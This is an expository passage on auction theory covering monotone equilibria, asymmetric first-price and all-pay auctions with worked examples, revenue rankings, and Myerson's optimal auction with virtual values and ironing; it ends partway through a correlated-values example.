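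The values in that example are correlated, but risk aversion can cause the same problem when values are independent. Suppose that a bidder in a uniform-price auction for two units gets utility √m from a profit of m, and that her second unit is worth 50 to her. One rival bids 45 for a single unit, and another bids either 45 or 34, with equal probability. If she bids 50 for her second unit, she wins both units at a price of 45. If she bids 30 for it, she wins one unit at a price of 45 or 34.

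| Value of first unit | Profit with high second bid | Profit with low second bid | Utility, high | Average utility, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5 or 16 | 3.16 | 3.12 |
| 100 | 60 | 55 or 66 | 7.75 | 7.77 |

The bidder makes the high bid for the second unit when the first is worth 50, but the low bid when the first is worth 100, because she then cares less about the extra profit from a second unit and is more willing to gamble on a low price for the first. Single crossing fails even though the second unit's value is the same in both cases.

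Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, solved this problem by changing the definition of a higher type. In an auction of two units, one type counts as higher than another if its first-unit value is at least as high and its second-unit value is higher by at least α times the difference in first-unit values. The number α is 0 for a risk-neutral bidder and grows with risk aversion. If α = 0.2, type (0.8, 0.54) is higher than type (0.6, 0.5), but type (0.8, 0.5) is not. With this order, a higher type always gains more utility from each extra unit, so single crossing holds again.

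Reny also needed a more general existence proof, because earlier methods assumed the ordinary order on types. He replaced convexity of the best-reply sets with contractibility, a weaker property. A set is contractible if one can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving the set. The symbol "+", for example, is contractible but not convex.

Reny gives a short proof that best-reply sets are contractible. Let s be any monotone best reply and let S be the largest one. A rule that follows s for types up to some cutoff and S for types above it is also a best reply, because every type still makes one of her best bids. It is monotone because s and S are both monotone and the higher types follow the larger rule. Moving the cutoff from the highest type to the lowest turns s continuously into S. A 1946 theorem by Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery then gives the fixed point.

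This argument requires only that each bidder has a monotone best reply when the opponents' strategies are monotone, and that the pointwise maximum of two such replies is also a monotone best reply. Single crossing and quasi-supermodularity are sufficient for these conditions but not necessary, so Reny's theorem covers the separate grids that Reny and Zamir used.

For risk-averse bidders with independent types, Reny proves that a uniform-price auction has an equilibrium that is monotone in the new order. He does not allow bids above a bidder's value, except for rounding up to the next possible bid. This excludes trivial equilibria in which one bidder bids very high for every unit and everyone else bids zero.

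Reny also covers auctions in which winners pay their own bids, if values are private and bidders have constant absolute risk aversion. Quasi-supermodularity can fail in these auctions. A higher bid for the first unit reduces the bidder's profit on it, so any profit on the second unit adds more to her utility. This gives her a reason to raise her first bid, but only if her second bid is low enough for the second unit to bring a profit. Reny proves directly that taking the larger of two best replies, component by component, gives another best reply.

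### Equilibria without dominated bids

A monotone equilibrium may still be implausible. In an example from He and colleagues, two bidders compete in a first-price auction. Bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 5, bidder 2's is uniform between 7 and 8, and bids are whole numbers from 0 to 8. It is an equilibrium for bidder 1 always to bid 5 and bidder 2 always to bid 6. Bidder 1 could win only by bidding more than her value, and bidder 2 can't do better by bidding 5, because a tie would halve her chance of winning. Both strategies are constant and therefore monotone. But a bid of 5 can never earn bidder 1 a profit, and it would lose her money if bidder 2 ever bid less than 5, so it is weakly dominated by a bid of 0.

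This auction also has a monotone equilibrium without dominated bids. He and colleagues show that other games satisfying the conditions of Athey, McAdams and Reny do not. In one of their games, player 1 makes two yes-or-no choices, written as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and player 2 effectively chooses between low and high. Types are independent and do not affect payoffs. The table lists player 1's payoff first:

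| Player 1's choice | Player 2 chooses low | Player 2 chooses high |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2, −1 | −7, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 7 | 7, −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 7 | 0, −1 |

A coin toss between (0, 1) and (1, 0) earns player 1 as much as (0, 0) or (1, 1) in both columns, and more against one of two other options that player 2 never wants to use, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) are weakly dominated. A monotone strategy cannot use both (0, 1) and (1, 0), because switching between them always lowers one coordinate. If player 1 avoids dominated choices, player 1 must therefore always choose the same one. If that is (0, 1), player 2 chooses high, and player 1 then prefers (1, 0). But player 2 responds to (1, 0) by choosing low, and player 1 then prefers (0, 1) again.

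There is an equilibrium without dominated choices, but it is not monotone. In it, the lowest 80% of player 1's types choose (0, 1) and the rest choose (1, 0), while the lowest 7/8 of player 2's types choose low. There is also a monotone equilibrium, in which player 1's types instead choose (0, 0) and (1, 1), both of which are dominated.

He and colleagues prove that two stronger conditions, increasing differences and supermodularity, restore the result. Supermodularity requires the payoffs from x ∨ y and x ∧ y to add up to at least as much as those from x and y. If expected payoffs satisfy both conditions whenever opponents use monotone strategies, the game has a monotone equilibrium without dominated choices. Each type's choice in this equilibrium also remains optimal if the others occasionally choose something else by accident.

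The game in the table has increasing differences but is not supermodular. In another example, each player has only two actions, so supermodularity is automatic, but increasing differences fails. If player 2 takes the higher action when her type is above x, player 1's gain from taking the higher action is

(7/4 − 2x) · (1 + x/6 − 2t/3),

where t is player 1's type. The second factor is always positive, so the sign does not depend on t and single crossing holds. The only monotone equilibrium has x = 7/8, where every type of player 1 is indifferent. If player 2 then makes occasional mistakes, the gain falls as t rises, so low types prefer the higher action and high types the lower one.

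The theorem applies to McAdams's uniform-price auction with independent types and risk-neutral bidders. He and colleagues extend it to first-price and all-pay auctions with continuous bids and affiliated types, but the all-pay result cannot hold as stated. Suppose two bidders' private values are equally likely to be both between 0 and 1/2 or both between 1/2 and 1, and are independent and uniform within each range. These values are affiliated.

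When both values are in the upper range, someone who makes the lowest bid almost never wins but still pays. At least one bidder must therefore bid 0 or stay out at the bottom of that range. If her rule is monotone, she never bids more than 0 in the lower range. If she bids 0 there, her rival wants to make the smallest positive bid, which does not exist. If she stays out, her rival wins with a bid of 0, and she would do better to outbid him slightly. So this auction has no monotone equilibrium. The argument does not carry over to first-price auctions, where losing bidders pay nothing.

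### When some combinations of values are impossible

The same distribution of values causes a different problem in first-price auctions. Suppose a rival whose value is above 1/2 always bids at least 0.5. A bidder with value 0.3 may strictly prefer a bid of 0.2 to a bid of 0.1, because the higher bid wins more often against a rival with a low value. A bidder with value 0.8 knows that her rival's value is above 1/2, so both bids lose and she is indifferent. Single crossing requires a strict preference for the higher bid to stay strict at higher values, so it fails here.

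Athey avoids such cases by assuming full support, which means that every combination of types is possible. Her argument about ties also uses this assumption, because it guarantees that if a bidder makes a certain bid with positive probability, every type of each rival assigns that bid positive probability.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues needed a result that does not assume full support for their 2025 paper on correlated values. They study auctions with discrete values, which may have no equilibrium without randomisation even with only two bidders whose values are independent and drawn from the same distribution. One can often treat randomisation as part of a bidder's type. Reny does this by giving each type that has positive probability an extra random number, which does not affect payoffs, and ordering types first by value and then by this number. Under a monotone rule in the enlarged game,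 a bidder with a given value chooses her bid at random but never bids less than someone with a lower value might.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also convert discrete values into continuous ones, but the resulting distribution never has full support, so Athey's theorem does not apply directly. They extend the theorem to affiliated private values whose density is constant on each of a finite number of blocks and may be zero on some of them. This implies that every first-price auction with discrete bids and discrete, affiliated private values has a monotone equilibrium, possibly with randomisation. If the bidders are symmetric, the auction has a symmetric monotone equilibrium.

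## First-price auctions with unequal bidders

When bidders differ, single crossing still makes their bidding rules increasing, and theorems by Athey and by Reny and Zamir show that most first-price auctions have an equilibrium. But each bidder's chance of winning now depends on bidding rules that differ from her own, so the single differential equation of the symmetric auction becomes a system of equations with one unknown function per bidder.

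### Two linked equations

Suppose a weak bidder and a strong bidder have independent private values with distributions F_w and F_s. It is easier to work with inverse bidding rules. Let φ_w(b) be the value at which the weak bidder bids b, and φ_s(b) the value at which the strong bidder does. If the weak bidder has value v and bids b, she wins when the strong bidder's value is below φ_s(b), so her expected payoff is (v − b) · F_s(φ_s(b)). Setting the slope of its logarithm to zero at v = φ_w(b), and doing the same for the strong bidder, gives

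f_s(φ_s)·φ_s′ / F_s(φ_s) = 1/(φ_w − b)

f_w(φ_w)·φ_w′ / F_w(φ_w) = 1/(φ_s − b),

where f_s and f_w are the densities and every φ is evaluated at b. The left-hand side is the proportional increase in the chance of winning from a slightly higher bid, and the right-hand side is the proportional loss of profit. The slope of each bidder's rule depends on the other bidder's profit margin, so neither equation can be solved separately.

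In a solution, every type's bid is optimal for the same reason as before. If a weak bidder with value v bids b, the slope of her log payoff is 1/(φ_w(b) − b) − 1/(v − b). This slope is positive below her equilibrium bid and negative above it.

Maskin and Riley (2000), in *Asymmetric Auctions*, give the boundary conditions for the two bidding rules. If both bidders' lowest value is 0, both rules start at a bid of 0. Both end at the same top bid, since bidding above a rival's top bid would waste money. The conditions do not determine the top bid, so one has to solve for it along with the rules.

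### A case with a formula

Suppose the weak bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the strong bidder's is uniform between 0 and 2. Then f/F is 1/v for both, and the equations become

φ_s′(φ_w − b) = φ_s and φ_w′(φ_s − b) = φ_w.

Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, solve such systems by adding the two equations. After rearrangement, the left-hand side is the derivative of φ_wφ_s and the right-hand side is the derivative of b(φ_w + φ_s). Both expressions are 0 at b = 0, so they are always equal:

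φ_wφ_s = b(φ_w + φ_s).

At the top bid the values are 1 and 2, so 2 = 3b and the top bid is 2/3. Using this relation to eliminate φ_s from the second equation leaves φ_w′ = φ_w(φ_w − b)/b². Its solutions, and the matching ones for φ_s, are

1/φ_w = 1/(2b) + kb and 1/φ_s = 1/(2b) − kb

for any constant k. The weak bidder's value must be 1 at b = 2/3, which gives k = 3/8. The inverse rules are therefore

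φ_w(b) = 2b/(1 + 3b²/4) and φ_s(b) = 2b/(1 − 3b²/4).

| Value | Weak bidder's bid | Strong bidder's bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.431 |
| 1.5 | – | 0.568 |
| 2 | – | 0.667 |

Suppose the weak bidder's value is drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and the strong bidder's, independently, from [0, 2]. Each would bid half her value against a rival with the same distribution as her own, but against each other the weak bidder bids more than half and the strong bidder less. A weak bidder with value 1 bids about 0.67 and beats a strong bidder with value 1.9, who bids about 0.65. The weak bidder wins a third of the time but has the higher value only a quarter of the time, so the object goes to the bidder with the lower value in one auction out of twelve.

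In the second-price auction, the bidder with the higher value always wins. On average, the two auctions divide the gains as follows:

| | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | 0.459 | 0.417 |
| Weak bidder's profit | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| Strong bidder's profit | 0.507 | 0.583 |
| Total | 1.063 | 1.083 |

The strong bidder loses 0.076 in the first-price auction. The seller gets 0.042 of this and the weak bidder 0.014, and the remaining 0.020 is lost because the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (2022) proves that the winner's expected value in a first-price auction is always at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86%, of the highest possible expected value. In the example it is 98%.

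### Why the bottom of the range causes trouble

For every k, the formula satisfies both differential equations and gives a bid of 0 at a value of 0. With k = 0, both bidders bid half their value, so the bids at values 1 and 2 differ. The equations do not determine a unique solution at the origin because the slope there, φ_w/(φ_s − b), is 0/0. All the solutions have nearly the same shape near 0. At a value of 0.1, the two equilibrium bids are 0.0501 and 0.0499, compared with 0.05 when k = 0. *Low and high types in asymmetric first-price auctions* (2002) shows more generally that the bids of low types do not depend on the distributions.

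Computing the bidding rules upwards from the bottom therefore fails. In *Numerical Analysis of Asymmetric First Price Auctions* (1994), Marshall, Meurer and colleagues studied coalitions of bidders, where each coalition's value is the highest of several uniform draws. Their upward calculations always followed a straight line that did not satisfy the conditions at the top. They instead used backward shooting, which means guessing the top bid, computing downwards and adjusting the guess until the rules reach 0.

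The uniform example shows how delicate it is. If we start from a guess B for the top bid, adding the equations gives

(φ_w − b)(φ_s − b) = b² + 2 − 3B.

With B = 0.67, the right-hand side is b² − 0.01, so the profit margins fall to zero at a bid of 0.1 and the rules cannot continue below it. These rules are the equilibrium of a different auction, with a minimum bid of 0.1. With B = 0.66, the right-hand side is still 0.02 at b = 0, so bidders with values of about 0.14 would bid zero. Computing rules that hold down to a bid of 0.01 requires knowing the top bid to within about 0.00003.

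Fibich and Gavish (2011) argue in *Numerical simulations of asymmetric first-price auctions* that a better backward solver cannot remove this instability, and that it gets worse with more bidders. They propose a method that imposes the boundary conditions at both ends together. A later paper, *Asymmetric first-price auctions*, analyses the origin as a saddle point, which makes it possible to compute upwards when values follow power laws. *Numerical Solution of Asymmetric Auctions* avoids differential equations. It restricts bidders to finitely many bids, finds the types that are indifferent between neighbouring bids, and refines the grid of bids.

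An approximation can sometimes avoid the problem. *The averaging principle* (2012) replaces slightly different bidders with identical ones who have the average distribution, with an error proportional to the square of the difference. In the example, the two distributions average to 3v/4 for values up to 1 and to 1/2 + v/4 for values from 1 to 2. Two identical bidders with this distribution would pay 0.458 on average, almost the same as the true 0.459, even though the original bidders are far from equal.

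### Existence and uniqueness

*First Price Auctions in the Asymmetric N Bidder Case* (Lebrun, 1999) proves that an equilibrium exists for any number of unequal bidders with independent private values. It also proves that the inverse bidding functions in every equilibrium solve the system of differential equations, so in principle solving the system finds all the equilibria. But more than one highest bid might satisfy the boundary conditions, so there might be several equilibria.

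*Uniqueness of equilibrium in sealed high-bid auctions* (Maskin and Riley, 2003) shows that a first-price auction has only one equilibrium if there are two bidders, each bidder's utility satisfies single crossing, and each has her lowest value with positive probability. The last assumption is mild, because a minimum bid slightly above the lowest value has the same effect by excluding bidders with values below it.

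Two equilibria cannot have different top bids. If the top bids were 0.6 and 0.7, each bidder would surely bid at most 0.6 in the first equilibrium but sometimes bid more in the second. Single crossing implies that the total gap between the two equilibria, measured in the logarithms of the probabilities that each bidder bids at most b, would then widen as b falls. But the gap must be zero at the lowest winning bid, where the probabilities are equal because the same types are shut out in both equilibria. The argument fails if the lowest values have probability zero, because the logarithms are then infinite at the bottom. Lebrun (2004), in *Uniqueness of the Equilibrium in First-Price Auctions*, covers this case by assuming that the distribution functions are log-concave at the highest of the bidders' lowest values.

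The equilibrium is unique only in the bids that can win. If one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 3 and 4, the stronger bidder always bids 1. The weaker bidder may bid her value, its square, or anything else that gives the stronger bidder no reason to bid less.

The result also means that identical bidders in a first-price auction have no asymmetric equilibrium under these assumptions, unlike in the second-price auction.

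### Who bids more aggressively

In the example, the weak bidder bids more than the strong bidder at every value. Maskin and Riley (2000) prove this for any two distributions that satisfy conditional stochastic dominance. Roughly, the strong bidder must be more likely to have a high value, even given that both values are below any particular number. The condition holds if f_s/F_s is greater than f_w/F_w at every value.

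Suppose this is true and the strong bidder's highest value is also higher than the weak bidder's. If the two bidding rules crossed, both bidders would make the same bid at the same value, so their profit margins would be equal. By the differential equations, φ_s would then rise more slowly than φ_w, so φ_s would be smaller just above the crossing. But φ_s is larger at the top bid, so it would have to cross φ_w again from below. That is impossible because φ_s rises more slowly than φ_w at every crossing. The rules therefore never cross, and the weak bidder always bids more for a given value.

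The strong bidder still tends to bid more because her values are higher. In the example, she bids less than 1/3 36% of the time, while the weak bidder does so 62% of the time. Maskin and Riley also show that, as in the example, strong bidders prefer the second-price or English auction and weak bidders prefer the first-price auction. They point out that local firms with tracts next to those for sale successfully lobbied for open timber auctions in the Pacific Northwest.

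Kaplan and Zamir show by example that, with a minimum bid, the bidding rules can cross even when one bidder's values stochastically dominate the other's above the minimum. A minimum bid can also make the rules simpler. Suppose the minimum is 0.4, one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the other's is uniform between 0.6 and 1.2. In equilibrium, the first bidder bids v/2 + 0.2 if their value v is at least 0.4, and the second bids v/2 + 0.1.

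### Which auction earns more

There is no general revenue ranking. Maskin and Riley describe three kinds of difference between bidders:

- **A shift.** If the weak bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the strong bidder's between 2 and 3, the strong bidder makes sure of winning by bidding 1. A second-price auction earns only 1/2 on average. The advantage also exists for smaller shifts. If the strong bidder's value is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, the first-price auction earns 0.573 and the second-price auction 0.479.
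- **A stretch.** The 0 to 1 against 0 to 2 example belongs here. If the strong bidder's range is 0 to 3, the first-price auction's lead grows to 0.538 against 0.444.
- **A weak bidder who may not want the object.** Suppose that the strong bidder values the object at 2, and the weak bidder values it at 2 or 0 with equal probability. The second-price auction earns 1. In a first-price auction, the strong bidder can earn 1 by bidding almost nothing, so she never bids more than 1. The weak bidder, when she wants the object, can then win by bidding slightly more than 1, so she earns at least 1/2 on average. The winner's value is always 2, which leaves the seller at most 1/2.

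Maskin and Riley suggest that the third case resembles the art market, where a keen buyer may have no serious rival. This could explain why auctioneers usually sell art in open auctions.

Kirkegaard (2012), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Ranking Asymmetric Auctions*, brought the earlier rankings under one theorem. Kirkegaard (2011), in *Ranking Asymmetric Auctions using the Dispersive Order*, states two conditions under which the first-price auction earns more with two bidders:

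1. f_s/F_s is at least f_w/F_w wherever both bidders' values can lie.
2. For every value v, the weak bidder's density at v is at least as high as the strong bidder's density at every value from v to r(v), where r(v) is the strong bidder's value at the same percentile.

Roughly, the strong bidder's values must be more spread out than the weak bidder's. In the uniform example, r(v) is 2v and the densities are 1 and 1/2, so both conditions hold. They fail if the weak bidder's value is zero half the time and otherwise has the same distribution as the strong bidder's, because her density is then only half as high as his. In that case, if positive values are uniform between 0 and 1, the first-price auction earns 0.150 and the second-price auction 0.167. Under Kirkegaard's conditions, the ranking also holds with reserve prices and with one strong bidder against several weak ones.

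### Three or more bidders

With n bidders, the condition for bidder i adds up the contributions of all her rivals:

Σ_{j≠i} f_j(φ_j)·φ_j′/F_j(φ_j) = 1/(φ_i − b).

These equations may require one of the bidding rules to decrease. Suppose that three bidders would all bid b, with profit margins of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The sums on the left must then be 10, 3.33 and 3.33. Each bidder's term appears in two of these sums, so the three terms add up to 8.33, and bidder 1's term would be 8.33 − 10 = −1.67. Since her bidding rule cannot decrease, she does not bid in this range. Bidders can also have different highest bids. For example, a bidder whose value never exceeds 1 cannot profitably match two rivals who have values up to 10 and often bid more than 1.

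To rule out such gaps and prove uniqueness, Maskin and Riley (2003) also assume that all bidders have the same highest possible value, that bidders with the same value have the same preferences, and that risk aversion does not increase with value.

Gaps in a bidder's range of bids are normal when each bidder has two possible values. *A first price auction with an arbitrary number of asymmetric bidders* (Doni and Menicucci, 2019) gives a formula for the case where bidders differ only in their chance of having the high value. In this case, every bidder except the two strongest has gaps in her bids, and the second-price auction always earns more than the first-price auction.

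When there are several weak and several strong bidders, the revenue ranking of auction formats can flip if the reserve price or the number of bidders of either kind changes (Kirkegaard 2021, *Ranking reversals in asymmetric auctions*). But there is always a range of reserve prices for which the first-price auction earns more (Kirkegaard 2016, *Ranking Asymmetric Auctions with Several Bidders*). As the number of bidders grows, first-price auctions with unequal bidders come to earn about the same as the other standard formats (Sela, Gavious and Fibich 2004, *Asymptotic Analysis of Large Auctions*).

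### Affiliated values

If values are affiliated, a bidder's beliefs about her rival depend on her own value, so the ratio f_s/F_s in the first equation becomes a conditional ratio that depends on φ_w as well as φ_s. Adding the equations no longer simplifies them. Reny and Zamir's theorem guarantees an equilibrium but does not give a formula for it or show that it is unique.

Milgrom and Weber's revenue ranking also fails when bidders are unequal. The uniform example, where the first-price auction earns more, is a counterexample because independent values are a special case of affiliated values.

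### New formulas

Ceesay, Doni and Menicucci (2025), in *Asymmetric Auctions with Discretely Distributed Valuations*, derive the unique first-price equilibrium for two bidders and three possible values. They find that the second-price auction often earns more than the first-price auction.

*An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (Ding, 2026) gives a formula for the all-pay auction that covers all bounded distributions of independent private values, provided that neither bidder has a value of 0 with positive probability. The all-pay auction is easier to solve than the first-price auction because a bidder who raises a bid by a dollar always pays the extra dollar, while in a first-price auction the bidder pays it only after winning.

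In an all-pay auction, let p_w and p_s be the probabilities that the weak and the strong bidder bid less than b, and let v_w and v_s be the values at which they bid b. The first-order conditions are v_w·p_s′ = 1 and v_s·p_w′ = 1. Dividing one by the other gives dp_w/v_w = dp_s/v_s. Because b does not appear in this equation, each side can be integrated separately from the highest bid down.

In the uniform example, v_w = p_w and v_s = 2p_s, so p_w = √p_s. The weak bidder bids (2/3)v³ and the strong bidder bids (2/3)(v/2)^(3/2). The top bid is again 2/3, but revenue is 13/30 (about 0.433), between the revenues of the other two auctions. The weak bidder no longer bids more aggressively than the strong bidder at every value. For example, a weak bidder with a value of 0.3 bids 0.018, the same as a strong bidder with a value of 0.18.

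Ding also shows that a stronger rival never makes a bidder better off in the all-pay auction. Starting from two identical bidders, making one weaker always lowers revenue. Making one slightly stronger can raise or lower it, because the stronger bidder has more to spend but the inequality reduces competition.

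## Which allocation rules can be implemented

A mechanism designer starts with an allocation rule, rather than a given auction, and looks for payments that lead bidders to report their types truthfully. Myerson (1981) explains in *Optimal Auction Design* why it is enough to study mechanisms in which bidders report truthfully. Given any equilibrium of any auction, the seller could instead ask bidders for their types and place the bid that each bidder's equilibrium rule assigns to the type she reported. If a bidder gained by lying, she would also have gained by bidding like another type in the original auction, so the original bidding rules would not be an equilibrium. Myerson calls this the revelation principle.

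### Why the chance of winning must rise with type

Suppose that bidders are risk-neutral and have independent private values. Let Q(s) be a bidder's chance of winning if she reports s and the others are truthful, and let T(s) be her expected payment. A truthful bidder with value v expects a profit of U(v) = vQ(v) − T(v). If she imitates type s, she earns what type s earns, plus v − s more each time she wins. Truthful reporting is therefore optimal if and only if, for all v and s,

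U(v) ≥ U(s) + (v − s)Q(s).

The same inequality with v and s exchanged gives an upper limit on U(v) − U(s). Together they are

(v − s)Q(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s)Q(v).

An allocation rule can be implemented only if a bidder's chance of winning, Q(v), never falls as the bidder's value v rises. For example, no payments can implement a rule that gives a bidder with value 0.4 an 80% chance of winning and a bidder with value 0.6 only a 50% chance. The extra 30 percentage points are worth 0.12 to the first bidder and 0.18 to the second. To keep the second bidder from claiming the better chance, the seller would have to charge at least 0.18 more for it, which is more than the first bidder would pay.

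Dividing the inequalities by v − s and letting s approach v shows that the slope of U is Q(v). This is an envelope argument: a bidder's report is already optimal, so a small increase in her value raises her profit only because each win is worth more. Adding up the slopes gives U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(s) ds, and the expected payment must be

T(v) = vQ(v) − ∫₀ᵛ Q(s) ds − U(0).

When two bidders have independent values uniform on [0, 1], an auction that always sells to the bidder with the higher value gives a bidder with value v a winning probability of Q(v) = v. If a bidder with value 0 has zero expected payoff, the expected payment is T(v) = v²/2. This is the all-pay bid found earlier, and dividing it by the probability of winning gives the first-price bid, v/2.

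Conversely, suppose that Q never falls as the type rises and that payments follow the formula. For v above s, U(v) − U(s) is the integral of Q from s to v, which is at least (v − s)Q(s) because Q is at least Q(s) over that range. A similar argument covers v below s, so truthful reporting is optimal. An allocation rule can therefore be made incentive compatible if and only if each bidder's chance of winning never falls as her type rises.

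The theorem relies on single crossing, which holds here because a higher type always gains more from a better chance of winning. *The Implementation Duality* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 2015) shows that single crossing still makes every increasing rule implementable when payoffs are not linear in money. *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (Tian and Hu, 2024) proves that single crossing is also necessary for every monotone rule to be implementable in a strong sense, assuming that money can compensate people for a change in outcome.

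Single crossing also means that the designer needs to check only whether types want to imitate their neighbours. Suppose that, of three types, the middle one does not want to imitate the lowest, and the highest does not want to imitate the middle one. The middle type finds her better chance of winning worth the extra price, so the highest type, who values winning more, would too. The highest type therefore likes the middle type's terms at least as much as the lowest type's. She likes her own terms at least as much as the middle type's, so she does not want to imitate the lowest type either.

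For dominant strategies, the same proof works with the other bidders' reports held fixed. Each bidder's chance of winning must then never fall as her own report rises, whatever the others report. If the rule is deterministic, a winner pays the lowest value she could have reported and still won. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, note that payments are not unique when bids are discrete. For example, if values can only be 1 or 2 and only a report of 2 wins, any price from 1 to 2 makes truthful reporting optimal.

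### Revenue equivalence

The payment formula contains only the allocation rule and the profit of the lowest type. Two auctions that allocate the object in the same way and leave the lowest types the same profit therefore earn the same average revenue, even if their payment rules differ. This result does not require bidders' values to have the same distribution. When the distributions differ, however, the first-price auction sometimes sells to the bidder with the lower value, unlike the second-price auction, so the two auctions can earn different revenue.

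The theorem also assumes risk neutrality, independent types and a range of types without gaps. Earlier examples showed that revenue can differ when bidders dislike risk or signals are affiliated. Carbajal and Ely (2012), in *Mechanism Design Without Revenue Equivalence*, study valuations that are neither convex nor smooth in the type. With such valuations, the allocation rule fixes only a range of possible profits for each type.

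### Virtual values

To find the auction that earns most, we can average the payment formula over a bidder's types. The profit of type v is the integral of Q up to v, so the chance of winning at s adds to the profit of every type above s, which is a fraction 1 − F(s) of all types. Collecting terms, a bidder's expected payment is

∫ Q(v) · ψ(v) · f(v) dv − U(0), where ψ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The function ψ(v) is the bidder's virtual value. Giving types near v a better chance of winning brings in v from each of them, but it also makes higher types more tempted to imitate them, so the seller must leave every higher type more profit. Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, equate the seller's problem with that of a monopolist who charges different prices in separate markets. Each bidder is a market, and her virtual value is the marginal revenue in that market.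 A monopolist who cuts the price just enough to sell one more unit gains v and loses (1 − F(v))/f(v) on the units already sold.

The seller's expected revenue is therefore the expected virtual value of the winner, provided the lowest types earn nothing. A seller who has no use for the object does best to give it to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all virtual values are negative. When virtual values rise with true values, which Myerson calls the regular case, this rule gives higher types a better chance of winning, so it is implementable.

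### Two auctions worked out

With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so ψ(v) = 2v − 1. The bidder with the higher value has the higher virtual value, and a bidder's virtual value is positive when their value is above 1/2. Myerson's auction is then a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2.

| Values | Probability | Average price | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
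| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| One above 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Neither above 1/2 | 1/4 | not sold | 0 |

Expected revenue is 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve. The seller fails to sell a quarter of the time but gets a better price when only one bidder's value is above 1/2. By revenue equivalence, a first-price auction with a minimum bid of 1/2 also earns 5/12. The best reserve is the same for any number of such bidders, because it depends only on where ψ is zero.

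Now suppose that the second bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 2. Her virtual value is v − (1 − v/2)/(1/2) = 2v − 2, so her reserve price is 1, while the first bidder's remains 1/2. If the values are 0.9 and 1.3, the virtual values are 0.8 and 0.6, and the first bidder wins although she values the object less. She pays 0.8, the lowest value with which she would still have won. The second, stronger bidder can win only if her value is at least 0.5 above the first bidder's. Because of this handicap, she gains less from pretending that her value is low.

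Revenue is the average of the highest virtual value, or of zero when both are negative. The two virtual values are uniform between −1 and 1 and between −2 and 2. The chance that both are below m is (m + 1)(m + 2)/8 for m between 0 and 1, and (m + 2)/4 for m between 1 and 2. Integrating one minus this chance from 0 to 2 gives 31/48, or about 0.646. Without reserve prices, the first-price auction earned 0.459 and the second-price auction 0.417. The auction that earns 0.646 treats the same bid differently depending on who makes it. The next section covers how much a seller loses if the rules must be anonymous.

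The seller needs to know the value distributions to calculate virtual values. But as Myerson points out, the payment rule keeps truthful reporting optimal for bidders even if the seller's estimates are wrong, so a mistake only lowers the seller's revenue. The seller may not discover the mistake. In *Stable Mechanisms* (Feng and Liu, 2026), a seller who posts a price learns only how often buyers accept it. In the regular case, only the optimal price persists when a little more information leaks, but in other cases a price that is better than nearby prices but not optimal can persist too.

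### Ironing

Virtual values do not always rise with true values. Suppose that a bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability 0.8 and uniform between 1 and 2 with probability 0.2. Her virtual value is 2v − 1.25 below 1 and 2v − 2 above it, so it drops from 0.75 to 0 at a value of 1. If the seller sold to the bidder with the highest virtual value, a bidder with value 1.1 and virtual value 0.2 would lose to a rival with value 0.9 and virtual value 0.55. Type 0.9 would have a better chance of winning than type 1.1, so this allocation rule is not implementable.

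Myerson's solution, now known as ironing, treats all types in a range around the drop alike. In the example, the range runs from 0.875 to 1.25. Because these types must all have the same chance of winning, only their average virtual value, 0.5, matters to the seller. Types just below the range have virtual values just under 0.5, and types just above it have virtual values just over 0.5, so the ironed values never fall. If two bidders both have values in the range, the seller chooses between them at random.

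### Relabelling the bidders

If the bidders are symmetric, the seller can treat them alike without losing revenue. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2011) proves this by averaging. Starting from any optimal mechanism, the seller assigns the bidders to its positions at random. Expected revenue is the same under every assignment because swapping symmetric bidders does not change the distribution of types. Truthful reporting is optimal under every assignment, so it is also optimal when a bidder does not know which assignment applies. The new mechanism is therefore symmetric and has the same expected revenue as the original.

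For example, suppose two bidders' values are independent and equally likely to be 1 or 2. The seller can offer the object to bidder 1 at a price of 2 and, if she refuses, to bidder 2 at the same price. This earns 2 three quarters of the time, for an average of 1.5, which is the most any mechanism can earn. The symmetric version tosses a coin to decide who gets the first offer. *Rank-preserving Multidimensional Mechanisms* (2022) points out that the symmetric mechanism may be random even if the original was not.

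The argument requires neither single crossing nor independence. *The Value of Knowing Your Enemy* (2014) applies it to symmetric bidders with correlated values and to dominant strategies. The argument does not identify the optimal mechanism, but it means the seller can search only among symmetric ones. If the bidders are asymmetric, the assignments no longer earn the same revenue.

### Correlated types

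Myerson also gives an example in which correlation between the bidders' values lets the seller take their entire profit. Two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6.

| Reports | Who gets the object | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both 100 | Either, by coin toss | The winner pays 100 |
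| One 100, one 10 | The bidder reporting 100 | She pays 100, and the other pays 30 |
| Both 10 | Either, by coin toss | The winner receives 5, and the other receives 15 |

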